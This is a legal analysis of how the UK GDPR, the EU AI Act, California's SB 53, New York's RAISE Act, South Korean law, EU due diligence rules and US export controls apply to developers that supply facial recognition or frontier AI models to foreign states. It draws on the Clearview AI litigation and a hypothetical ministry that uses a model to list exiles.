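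The Commissioner's reading would have led to the same result. On either reading, Clearview could escape only if a rule such as state immunity protected it, and the judges found none that did. They found no protection for its services to private contractors either, because a company that challenges a penalty has to prove its case, and Clearview had not shown that these contractors exercised sovereign authority. The Commissioner's barrister argued that proving this would take evidence of the specific tasks each contractor performed and the terms on which it worked for the state.

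### Regulating a state by the back door

Clearview's reading of the exclusion rested on a longer argument:

1. One state may not regulate how another does its policing or security work.
2. Legislators do not write provisions that achieve nothing. International law already protects foreign states from EU regulation, and the EU treaties already leave national security to the member states, so Article 2(2)(a) must exclude something else.
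3. What remains is private companies that process data "in the course of" a state's work.
4. When an officer uploads a photograph, Clearview's search and the officer's investigation become "two sides of the same coin".
5. An order against Clearview would change the tool that the officer uses, and so make the foreign state work differently.
6. Regulating Clearview is therefore a way to regulate its customers, and Article 2(2)(a) exists to prevent this.

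Nobody disputed that the UK cannot regulate foreign police. But the judges applied the point about useless provisions to Clearview's own argument, because if international law already protected companies like Clearview, a special exclusion for them would be useless too. The argument therefore works only if EU legislators chose to protect foreign states' suppliers more than international law requires, and the judges found no sign of this in the text. They also thought that reassuring member states about their reserved powers was a legitimate, if modest, purpose for the exclusion.

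The judges were also unconvinced that the two activities merge. Clearview builds the database before the officer uploads anything, and the officer uses the results after Clearview has finished. Even during a search they do separate tasks in turn, with the officer uploading an image and Clearview then searching the database. The judges saw the activities as no more merged than in any other exchange of electronic data between two parties.

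They said less about whether an order would change how foreign police work. Proops accepted that states can do their policing without Clearview. Still, if Clearview deleted part of its database, some searches that now succeed would fail. The Upper Tribunal held that an independent supplier does not share its customers' immunity. That rebuts the claim that the law forbids regulation, but it doesn't settle whether regulators should hold back.

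### The Court of Appeal hearing

In December 2025, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argued its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

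Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three grounds of appeal. His account comes from the written argument of Privacy International, which is on the regulator's side. Ground 1 is whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK. Ground 2 is whether its processing is related to its customers' monitoring. Ground 3 is whether the processing escapes the UK GDPR because it forms part of a service to foreign states. The result depends on how the answers combine:

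- If Clearview itself monitors people, it loses the appeal.
- If it does not, and its work is not related to its customers' monitoring either, it wins because the territorial link is missing.
- If it does not, but its work is related to its customers' monitoring, the outcome depends on whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law.

Clearview must therefore win on Ground 1 and at least one other ground. The court could dismiss the appeal on Ground 1 alone without addressing foreign state customers, which would leave the Upper Tribunal's ruling as the main authority on that question. If Clearview wins on Grounds 1 and 2, the UK GDPR will reach fewer foreign companies, whether they sell to governments or only to private businesses. A win that depended on Ground 3 would mainly help companies that supply governments. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December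 2026.

### The case for restraint

Proops argued more broadly that the GDPR's drafters accepted incomplete protection to maintain good relations with other states. The GDPR does not try to stop foreign governments' own mass surveillance, although this affects millions of Europeans. Its sanctions are also severe, since a regulator can order a company to stop processing data altogether. Clearview's customers use its service to identify victims of crime as well as suspects, so an order that weakens the service could also harm innocent people.

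She found some support in *Google v CNIL* (2019). The French regulator had told Google that whenever it agreed to remove links about a person, it must do so worldwide. The Court of Justice held that EU law required removal only within the EU, partly because other countries weigh privacy against access to information differently. The Upper Tribunal distinguished the case because the ruling depended on the wording of a different rule. But countries also differ over how much privacy to give up for better policing.

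The argument looks stronger with the roles reversed. Suppose a London company runs a face search for British police, and a foreign regulator orders it to delete everyone who lives in that regulator's country. The British government would say that Parliament has already made rules for police data, that British courts apply them, and that a foreign official cannot know which investigations would fail because of the deletions. It would also refuse to let a foreign official inspect records of police searches. It might add that a hostile government could use such an order to remove its own spies from the database. If dozens of countries issued similar orders, British police could use the tool only to identify people living in countries that had not objected.

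An order limited to one country's residents may also be hard to carry out. After a 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview blocked the photographs it could trace to that state, but it estimated that only 2% of its images carried location data. To be sure of deleting all images of UK residents, it might have to delete images of many other people as well, which would help explain its fear for the business.

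However, Article 3(2)(b) is already somewhat limited. It covers only people in the territory, and only what they do there. An order under it leaves foreign police free to build their own database. Privacy International also warns of an accountability gap if the law exempts both a state and the private company that serves it. The Commissioner's barrister gave the example of a British customer. UK police follow a separate data protection regime for law enforcement, which would not cover Clearview. If the GDPR did not cover Clearview either, no data protection law would apply to its part of the work.

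With a foreign customer, the gap could be wider. In the running example, the exiles in country C would have only the law of country B to protect them, and B's government is the one listing them. The case for restraint is therefore strong where an order would limit what a state's police can do with data about people in their own country, but much weaker where the data is about what C's residents do in C. In cases between these two, a tribunal can confirm the regulator's power and still reduce a penalty or narrow an order that does disproportionate harm abroad.

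### Microsoft and the Irish complaint

A company with an office in the regulator's territory cannot use Clearview's territorial arguments. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of Israeli military data, including recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's main European subsidiary is in Ireland, and the company held the recordings on servers in the Netherlands.

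Article 3(1) covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, wherever the processing happens and whether or not anyone monitored people in the EU. According to the Board's guidelines, the GDPR protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence. So if the storage was part of the Irish subsidiary's activities, the GDPR covers Microsoft's role in it, even though the people on the recordings live in Gaza and the West Bank.

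The complaint against Microsoft is harder to win in other respects. Clearview chose what to collect and built its own database, while Microsoft stored what an Israeli intelligence unit sent it. That probably makes Microsoft a processor, which has fewer duties than a controller. A processor also works on its customer's instructions, so Microsoft could argue more convincingly than Clearview, which stressed its independence, that it acted for a state. *Schrems II* helps the complainants because the exclusion for national security protects EU member states, not Israel. But in that case a private company controlled the data and American agencies might see it later, whereas the Israeli unit controlled these recordings from the start.

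The regulator's legal position would be strongest if it examined Microsoft's own conduct, such as what the company checked before agreeing to store the data. Israel could object strongly if the regulator demanded the recordings themselves. Microsoft cut off some of the military's services in September 2025, but a regulator can still penalise past processing.

### What would bring a frontier model under the same law

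Suppose country C is the UK and the developer in country A has no office there. The developer copied large parts of the public internet to train its model, including pages about UK residents. This resembles what Clearview does, and the Upper Tribunal's definition of monitoring does not require a human observer. But the structure of Clearview's database mattered. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, a note by the law firm Ashfords, explains that this structure allowed someone to identify and analyse individuals later. Developers do not normally organise training data by person, and they collect it to give a model general abilities rather than to profile anyone.

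It would also be hard to show that the training was related to the ministry's monitoring. Clearview's database existed only for its customers' searches, whereas a frontier model has many uses. The regulator would have a better case if the developer kept a searchable archive of profiles, or trained a special version to recognise people and sold it to police. Privacy International already mentions the possibility that people will use public generative AI tools for facial recognition.

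The ministry's queries are a much stronger basis for regulation than the training data. Under hosted access, the developer's servers analyse the exiles' records to pick out people for officers to question. This fits well with the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates a person, including their behaviour, location or movements. The law applies even if the developer does not log the queries, because reading and ranking the records is already processing. If the developer did keep logs, the regulator could examine that storage too and use the logs as evidence. A promise to the ministry not to keep queries therefore makes a breach harder to prove, but does not exempt the developer from the law.

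Hosted access might remain covered even if Clearview wins its appeal. Clearview says that it only collects and sorts pictures, and that monitoring requires further analysis or use of the data. The hosted model does analyse what the exiles have been doing, so the developer would have to argue that only the ministry is monitoring anyone and that the model is only the ministry's tool.

A developer's usage policy could affect its legal role. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview and its customers were joint controllers of the searches, partly because Clearview's terms allowed only certain purposes. By the same reasoning, a developer that decides what governments may do with its model could be a joint controller, while one that accepts any lawful use looks more like a processor. A strict policy could therefore give the developer more duties under the GDPR, though it should also have kept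 the ministry from listing exiles.

On-premises deployment changes the result, because the GDPR regulates the processing of data, not the sale of software. Once the ministry runs the model on its own computers, the developer no longer processes the exiles' records, unless its engineers handle them while giving support. The ministry does process them, but the UK cannot regulate a foreign ministry. The regulator would have only the weak argument about training data. In a staffed system, the developer's engineers handle the records, so the law could apply, but they also have the best claim to share the ministry's immunity.

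If a developer's London office negotiated the contract or maintained the service, the regulator could rely on Article 3(1) and would not have to prove that anyone monitored people in the UK. The developer would also lose the argument about foreign state customers that Clearview is making under Ground 3, because the UK GDPR's exclusion for activities outside EU law limits only Article 3(2), the rule for companies without a UK establishment.

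## Which AI laws cover a model supplied to a foreign state

Data protection law applies to developers that handle people's records. AI laws instead apply to those that sell a system or train a very large model, so they might cover a developer that hands over the weights and never sees the exiles' data. However, many AI laws exempt national security, and some of these exemptions are broad enough to benefit private suppliers too.

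The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. It distinguishes an AI system, such as the software that draws up the ministry's lists, from a general-purpose AI model, such as the frontier model the software relies on. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the running example, the developer is the provider and the ministry is normally the deployer.

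The Act bans some practices, regulates "high-risk" systems (including many police tools), and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules do not yet apply to police tools because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Omnibus did not change the parts of the Act that decide whether it covers foreign sales.

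### When the EU AI Act applies

Those parts are in Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces with the recitals that explain it. Three links to the EU can bring a supplier under the Act:

1. The supplier places a system or model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, for payment or free.
2. It puts a system into service in the EU, by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use or by using it itself.
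3. It is based outside the EU, but someone uses the system's output in the EU.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat access through the cloud or a programming interface as supply, like a download or a physical copy. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rules on prohibited practices just by handing over the weights, as it largely can under the GDPR. Whether the rules apply depends on where the customer is and where the output goes.

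Suppose country C is an EU member state, and the developer and the ministry are both outside the EU. A sale to the ministry places nothing on the EU market and puts nothing into service there, so the AI Act can apply only if the output is used in the EU. If the ministry's agents use the list to find exiles in C, that condition is met, and Article 2(1)(c) covers both the provider and the deployer. If officers instead wait to question an exile at the airport when she flies home, they use the list in country B, and the Act doesn't apply.

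The developer would answer that it never meant anyone to use the lists in Europe. It could cite Recital 22, which refers to output "intended to be used in the Union" and gives the example of a European company that has a foreign contractor process its data and send back the results. But the article itself doesn't mention intention, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Whether or not intention matters, a regulator has to prove where the agents used the lists, which is easier if the developer hosted the model and kept logs.

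Article 2 also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", which might include the exiles. The clause lets such people use the Act's remedies, such as complaining to an authority, but it probably does not create duties for a supplier that has none of the three links.

### How an exclusion by purpose frees private suppliers

A developer with a link to the EU may still fall outside the Act under Article 2(3), which excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved. The Act also excludes systems supplied only outside the EU if people in the EU use the output exclusively for those purposes.

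The AI Act's exclusion depends on what a system is for, so a company can benefit from it without being part of a state or acting as its agent. If a European company builds a system solely for one intelligence agency, the Act exempts both the company's sale and the agency's use. Under the Upper Tribunal's reading of the GDPR, the company would still be responsible for its own handling of data. Clearview wanted to read a similar exclusion into the GDPR, but even the AI Act's wording would not have helped it, because some of its customers were ordinary police forces.

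In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion may conflict with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. On her reading, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) confined the national security exception to purely governmental practices, so EU law applies once a state involves private companies in a field that EU law covers. She thinks this case law ranks above the AI Act. But the court was limiting what governments can do under existing EU rules, and it does not obviously follow that legislators must extend a new law to every private supplier. She argues more convincingly that the AI Act leaves data protection law in place, so a supplier that escapes the Act may still have duties under the GDPR.

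The exclusion does not specify whose national security counts. Only its opening sentence, about areas outside EU law, mentions the member states, so a developer could argue that the rest covers any state's security, including country B's. The exiles would reply that Recital 24 justifies the exclusion by the treaty clause that leaves national security to the member states, and that the Court of Justice confined that clause to member states in *Schrems II*. The exiles have the better argument, since it would be strange for European legislators to exempt a tool because foreign agents use it against people living in Europe, but the wording gives the developer a real chance.

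The ministry's purpose might not qualify as national security anyway. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against threats such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. Exiles who criticise a government online are seldom such a threat. Questioning people is ordinary police work, and the Act's definition of law enforcement includes guarding against threats to "public security". Vogiatzoglou explains that the court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security partly by how serious and immediate they are. A supplier can hardly apply that test when it sells a system, because it cannot know what threats the customer will later face.

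### What "exclusively" means for dual-use systems

Most security technology has more than one use, and Recital 24 sets out what happens in three situations:

- If a provider sells a system for national security and also for policing or civilian purposes, the Act applies and the provider has to comply.
- If a provider sells a system only for national security and someone later uses it for policing, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The user must make sure that the system complies.
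- If a provider sells a system for civilian or police purposes and an agency uses it for national security, the agency's use is exempt.

A system built on a frontier model and sold to many kinds of customer will almost never be exclusively for national security. In an example from the European Commission, a company that offers remote facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security has all the duties of an ordinary provider. An interior ministry usually runs the police and often a security service as well, so a developer that sells it one system for both has the same duties.

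Dual use thus keeps the supplier under the Act but leaves the agency free to use the product for security work. It also gives suppliers a reason to build two products. Vogiatzoglou expects a company that serves both markets to need at least one system that complies with the Act and another that does not. She doubts that separate security products will be profitable, and she may be right about specialised software. But a frontier developer can make a separate version much more cheaply by giving the same model different instructions and fewer restrictions. The exclusion would then depend on whether the ministry kept the security version away from its police.

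### Foreign authorities that cooperate with Europe

Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under an agreement on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, provided that the foreign country has adequate safeguards for people's rights. Under Recital 22, the exemption may also cover organisations the foreign country has entrusted with specific tasks in support of that cooperation. European supervisory authorities assess those safeguards, and European police who receive the output remain responsible for using it lawfully.

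If country B sends its list to C's police under such an agreement and asks for help finding the people on it, the ministry is exempt provided the safeguards are adequate. A developer whose engineers run the system for that purpose might share the exemption, but one that only sold the software has no obvious claim to it. A government that persecutes its critics should fail the safeguards test, but the authorities applying the test may be reluctant to declare a partner's promises worthless.

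The exemption also suggests that legislators expected the Act to cover other foreign authorities. The Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities, and a foreign ministry whose agents use the output in C fits that definition. A regulator that tried to fine the ministry would face state immunity, so in practice the developer is the easier target.

### Whether the exclusion frees the model as well

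The security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act refers only to "AI systems". In the official text from the Council of the European Union, other exclusions in the same article, such as the one for scientific research, refer to "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a system built only for an intelligence agency is exempt, but the general-purpose model inside it is not.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. A developer that sells its model to European businesses must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, it must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The developer still has these duties if it also sells the model to a foreign state, whatever the state's purpose.

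The duties offer the exiles little protection, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A widespread threat to public safety or fundamental rights could qualify, but one ministry's surveillance of a few hundred people probably would not. A developer could also train a separate model, supply it only to country B, and so never place it on the EU market.

The developer might keep an unreleased model in-house and have its engineers send the ministry only the finished lists. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company uses only internally.

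### The export gap

The EU AI Act is weakest when the developer is based in the EU. Suppose a developer in France builds a system that uses only profiles of exiles' personality and habits to predict which of them will commit crimes. Article 5 bans this practice in the EU. Breaching the bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

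If the developer sells the system only to the ministry in country B, none of the three links exists. The developer places nothing on the EU market and puts nothing into service there, and the link based on output covers only companies outside the EU. The Act does not apply to building the system in France either, because Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a system reaches the market.

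The Act could still reach the French company as a deployer, because it covers any deployer based in the EU and bans using these systems as well as selling them. With on-premises deployment, the ministry is clearly the user. With hosted access, the ministry normally still decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. The answer is less clear if the developer's engineers staff the system. The European Commission considers an organisation to be the deployer even if outside contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control, so the engineers would not make the company a deployer as long as the ministry directed them. If the company decided how to run the system and sold the ministry a finished list, the ban on use could apply.

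Article 5's ban on systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet is harder to avoid by selling abroad. A European company that copied Clearview's business would run such a system itself before it had any customers, so its own use would probably breach the ban even if every customer were a foreign police force. The company might argue that it was still only developing a product. If it instead sold the collecting software and the foreign police built the database, the ban would not cover it.

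The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have applied the Act to companies in the EU that supplied prohibited systems outside it. In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Amnesty International called it a "flagrant double-standard" to restrict these technologies at home but allow their export. It pointed out that China had already used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs.

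The final Act does not contain Parliament's clause. Talks on scope ended without agreement in October 2023. In November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note preparing the last round of negotiations, recorded that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on prohibited practices. The Council's presidency proposed accepting only some of the domestic bans Parliament wanted. The note's introduction does not discuss exports, but governments resisting further bans at home had little reason to accept one on sales abroad.

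Putting an export ban in this Act also faces a legal objection. Most of the Act's prohibitions rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a sale from France to country B does not take place in that market. Exports fit better under trade policy, and the EU's dual-use regulation already requires a licence to export some surveillance tools. But this objection only concerns which law should contain the ban. Country B would have little ground to complain of interference, since states routinely control what their own companies export.

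Legislators again left out exports in 2026, when the Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Like the earlier bans, these cover only placing on the market, putting into service and use. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European digital rights network EDRi and other groups, complained that companies can still develop and export systems that they may not sell in the EU. Enforcement has been slow even within the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the first bans a year after they took effect in February 2025.

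### California and New York regulate the developer

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its duties on the company that trains a frontier model, so they still apply when the customer is a foreign state. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

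The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The third party doesn't have to be in California or be a private business, so supplying a foreign ministry counts. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to DLA Piper (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the report must include the model's intended uses and general restrictions on its use. A developer that substantially modified its frontier model for the ministry would therefore have to publish a report on it. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and US national security, but not simply because the foreign state wants secrecy.

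SB 53 also covers internal use, which the EU's Act may not. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law would therefore still cover a Californian developer that kept its model in-house and sent a foreign state only the model's answers.

Goodwin reports that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The definition has no matching exemption for foreign governments, so a developer cannot ignore a catastrophic risk just because it arises from a foreign ministry's lawful work.

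SB 53 covers the developer well but does little about the surveillance. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If a ministry uses the model to draw up lists and then jails people one at a time, the harm does not meet this definition. SB 53 could require the developer to explain how it guards against catastrophic risks, but not to stop serving the ministry.

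New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

Unlike SB 53, RAISE has an express territorial limit. It covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher. If a developer sells a model to New Yorkers, RAISE covers that model wherever the developer's other customers are. A developer that trained a separate model in California and supplied it only to country B could argue that RAISE does not apply to that model.

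RAISE also takes account of the developer's loss of control after an on-premises deployment. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the incident report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. A ministry that retrains the weights and shares nothing would leave the developer with little to report. This is fair to the developer, but regulators will learn less about a model the more isolated its installation is.

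Federal law could override, or preempt, both state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by March 31, 2026, when Cooley described the states as filling the gap. According to Davis Polk, the office that administers New York's law can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports.

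State laws that regulate foreign sales run a particular risk of federal preemption. In 2000 the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the president control over sanctions on that country. In 2003 it struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy. SB 53 and RAISE are safer because they treat all customers alike. Amending SB 53 to forbid sales to governments that persecute exiles would protect exiles better but make the law much easier to challenge.

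### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. It does not apply to AI developed or used solely for national defence or national security. The Act leaves the details of this exclusion to a presidential decree.

If country C is South Korea, the exiles may not count as "users". The Act defines users as people who receive an AI product or service, and has a separate term for people whom AI affects. The exiles do not use the ministry's system, so a foreign developer could argue that a sale to country B affects neither Korean users nor the Korean market.

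If the developer is based in South Korea, the country's AI Act covers what it does at home, without relying on the clause about foreign conduct. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and the Act has no express exemption for exports. It does exclude systems used solely for security, which raises the same questions as the EU's exclusion, since a ministry that also runs the police is not using the system solely for security. But the penalties would hardly deter a frontier developer with a large government contract, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

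*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions comparable to the EU's across its sample. It also cautions that governments often regulate military and security AI through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. Exiles in country C may therefore be unable to find out whether any rule in country A governs the sale.

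The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and private companies that act for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to activities that protect "its national security interests".

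If country A is a party to the treaty, it can exempt work that serves "its" security, but a sale that serves country B's security does not obviously qualify. A party that relies on the exemption must still respect international law, including human rights law. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. The treaty binds states, so a regulator cannot fine the developer under it until country A passes a law to implement it.

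### Due diligence that follows the company abroad

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) of 2024 comes closer to regulating exports. It requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment anywhere in the world, and to prevent or end it. The rights it lists include liberty, privacy and freedom from torture. The directive also covers foreign companies with enough turnover in the EU, and it applies to a covered company's activities even when they involve no sales there.

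The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires the companies it covers to examine their own operations, those of their subsidiaries, and their "chain of activities". The chain covers suppliers broadly, but after a sale it covers little beyond the distribution, transport and storage of a product by businesses acting for the company. It does not include what a customer does with the product, so a developer that delivers model weights to a ministry has no clear duty under the directive to examine how the ministry uses them.

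A developer that provides hosted access or a staffed system still operates the model. If its servers or engineers produce a list of exiles, it can hardly claim that this is no part of its operations. It might still argue that the harm comes from the ministry's later decision to arrest someone, but that argument is less convincing for the loss of privacy, which happens when the model analyses the exiles' messages.

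Export licences reduce the directive's reach further. Once a government has authorised the export of a controlled product, the directive no longer counts the product's distribution, transport and storage as part of the chain. The licence does not expressly exempt the developer's own operations. The rule prevents two authorities from judging the same shipment, but it relies on the licensing authority having looked closely at human rights.

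In early 2026 the EU cut back the directive before it had taken effect. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Many specialised surveillance vendors and some AI developers are too small to be covered. The EU also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and dropped its common rule on civil liability, so victims must rely on national law to sue. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029.

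### The running example under each law

The table applies to a developer large enough to meet each law's thresholds and a ministry that uses the system for policing as well as national security.

| Law | Hosted access | On-premises deployment | Staffed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: developer in the EU, lists used only in country B | Does not normally apply | Does not apply | Applies only if the developer, not the ministry, controls the use |
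| EU AI Act: developer outside the EU, ministry's agents use the lists in the EU | Probably applies; logs may prove the use | Probably applies, but the use is hard to prove | Probably applies; the engineers may know of the use |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Apply if the developer also places the same model on the EU market | The same | The same; unclear for a model used only internally |
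| California's SB 53 | Applies, but the surveillance is not a catastrophic risk | The same | The same; also covers internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Applies if the model has a link to New York | The same; reports may be limited if the ministry modifies the model | Applies if the model has a link to New York |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: developer in South Korea | Probably applies, with low fines | The same | The same |
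| Council of Europe convention | Binds country A if it is a party, not the developer | The same | The same |
| CSDDD, from July 2029 | Arguably applies to the developer's own operations | Does not cover the ministry's use | Applies to the engineers' work as part of the developer's operations |

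## Export controls: permission from the supplier's own government

Export law can reach the foreign sales that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover. It requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to another country. State immunity doesn't prevent this, because the exporting government is regulating its own company, usually before the customer state has used anything. Refusing a licence doesn't order the customer state to do anything or put its officials on trial, and that state had no right to demand the export.

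Suppliers often argue that a court should hold back because their customer is a state, but in export law a state customer can be the reason for the control. A licensing official may ask how the customer has treated exiles, read intelligence reports about it, and refuse the sale on a suspicion that no court would accept as proof. The act of state doctrine doesn't arise, because the official is predicting what the customer state will do. When the United States blacklisted NSO and three other companies in November 2021, it said that it was taking no action against the countries where they were based, according to JNS's *US blacklists Israeli cyber-surveillance companies NSO Group and Candiru*.

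### How the American system works

American rules matter most for frontier models because they cover the leading US developers and most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations and decides on licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS publishes a control list that describes items in technical terms, including advanced AI chips and software for operating hacking tools. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. Companies can send unlisted items to most countries without a licence. Since October 2020, BIS has considered human rights, including the risk of abusive surveillance, when it reviews licence applications for almost any item.

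A product that could otherwise be exported without permission can require it because of its planned use. A company needs permission to sell an ordinary industrial pump if it knows the pump will help a foreign programme make chemical weapons. The same goes for products that will support military intelligence in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

BIS also restricts exports according to who will use them. It keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, and it restricts sales to "military end users" in certain countries. Its definition of that term includes national police, so an interior ministry can count as a military end user. For Russia and Belarus this restriction covers every item under US jurisdiction, but for China and a few other countries it covers only certain listed items.

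Finally, BIS limits what Americans may do, even if they export nothing. US citizens, residents and companies need a licence to support the military intelligence services of countries such as China, Russia and Iran, including by working under a contract. These limits don't cover work for a civilian interior ministry. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending them to civilian intelligence agencies and to police and security forces in some countries, along with a new control on some facial recognition systems. BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

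### Closed model weights came off the list in November 2026

In its last week in office, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list. It did this through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered models whose developers do not publish the weights and that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the scale that California's SB 53 also uses. An on-premises sale of such a model to a foreign ministry would normally have needed a licence.

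The control never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The rule remained in the regulations for the next year and a half. BIS submitted a final rule to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, considered the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office treated the decision not to enforce as a rule itself, covered by the law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. Commerce had not submitted the decision.

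BIS formally repealed the control on November 19, 2026, in a rule mostly about something else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the classification for model weights is gone. BIS also deleted a companion provision that had claimed US jurisdiction over some weights produced abroad, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

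American law now treats a closed model's weights much like ordinary commercial software. A developer still needs permission to send them to a company on the Entity List, to an embargoed country or for a forbidden use, but not to most foreign ministries. Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomes this. He calls the control on weights central planning and says the AI Diffusion Rule drove allied governments towards non-American hardware. He may be right about the quotas on chips, which were the larger part of the rule. Weights differ because country A can't be sure of having any control over them after delivery.

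### Hosted access and the Remote Access Security Act

Hosted access has been outside export controls for longer. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, and repeated this in 2014. It took the same view of software that foreigners use remotely on a US server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces these opinions. They closely fit a hosted frontier model, because the ministry using it never receives a copy.

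A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would change this by letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced the Senate version in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress on July 30, 2026.

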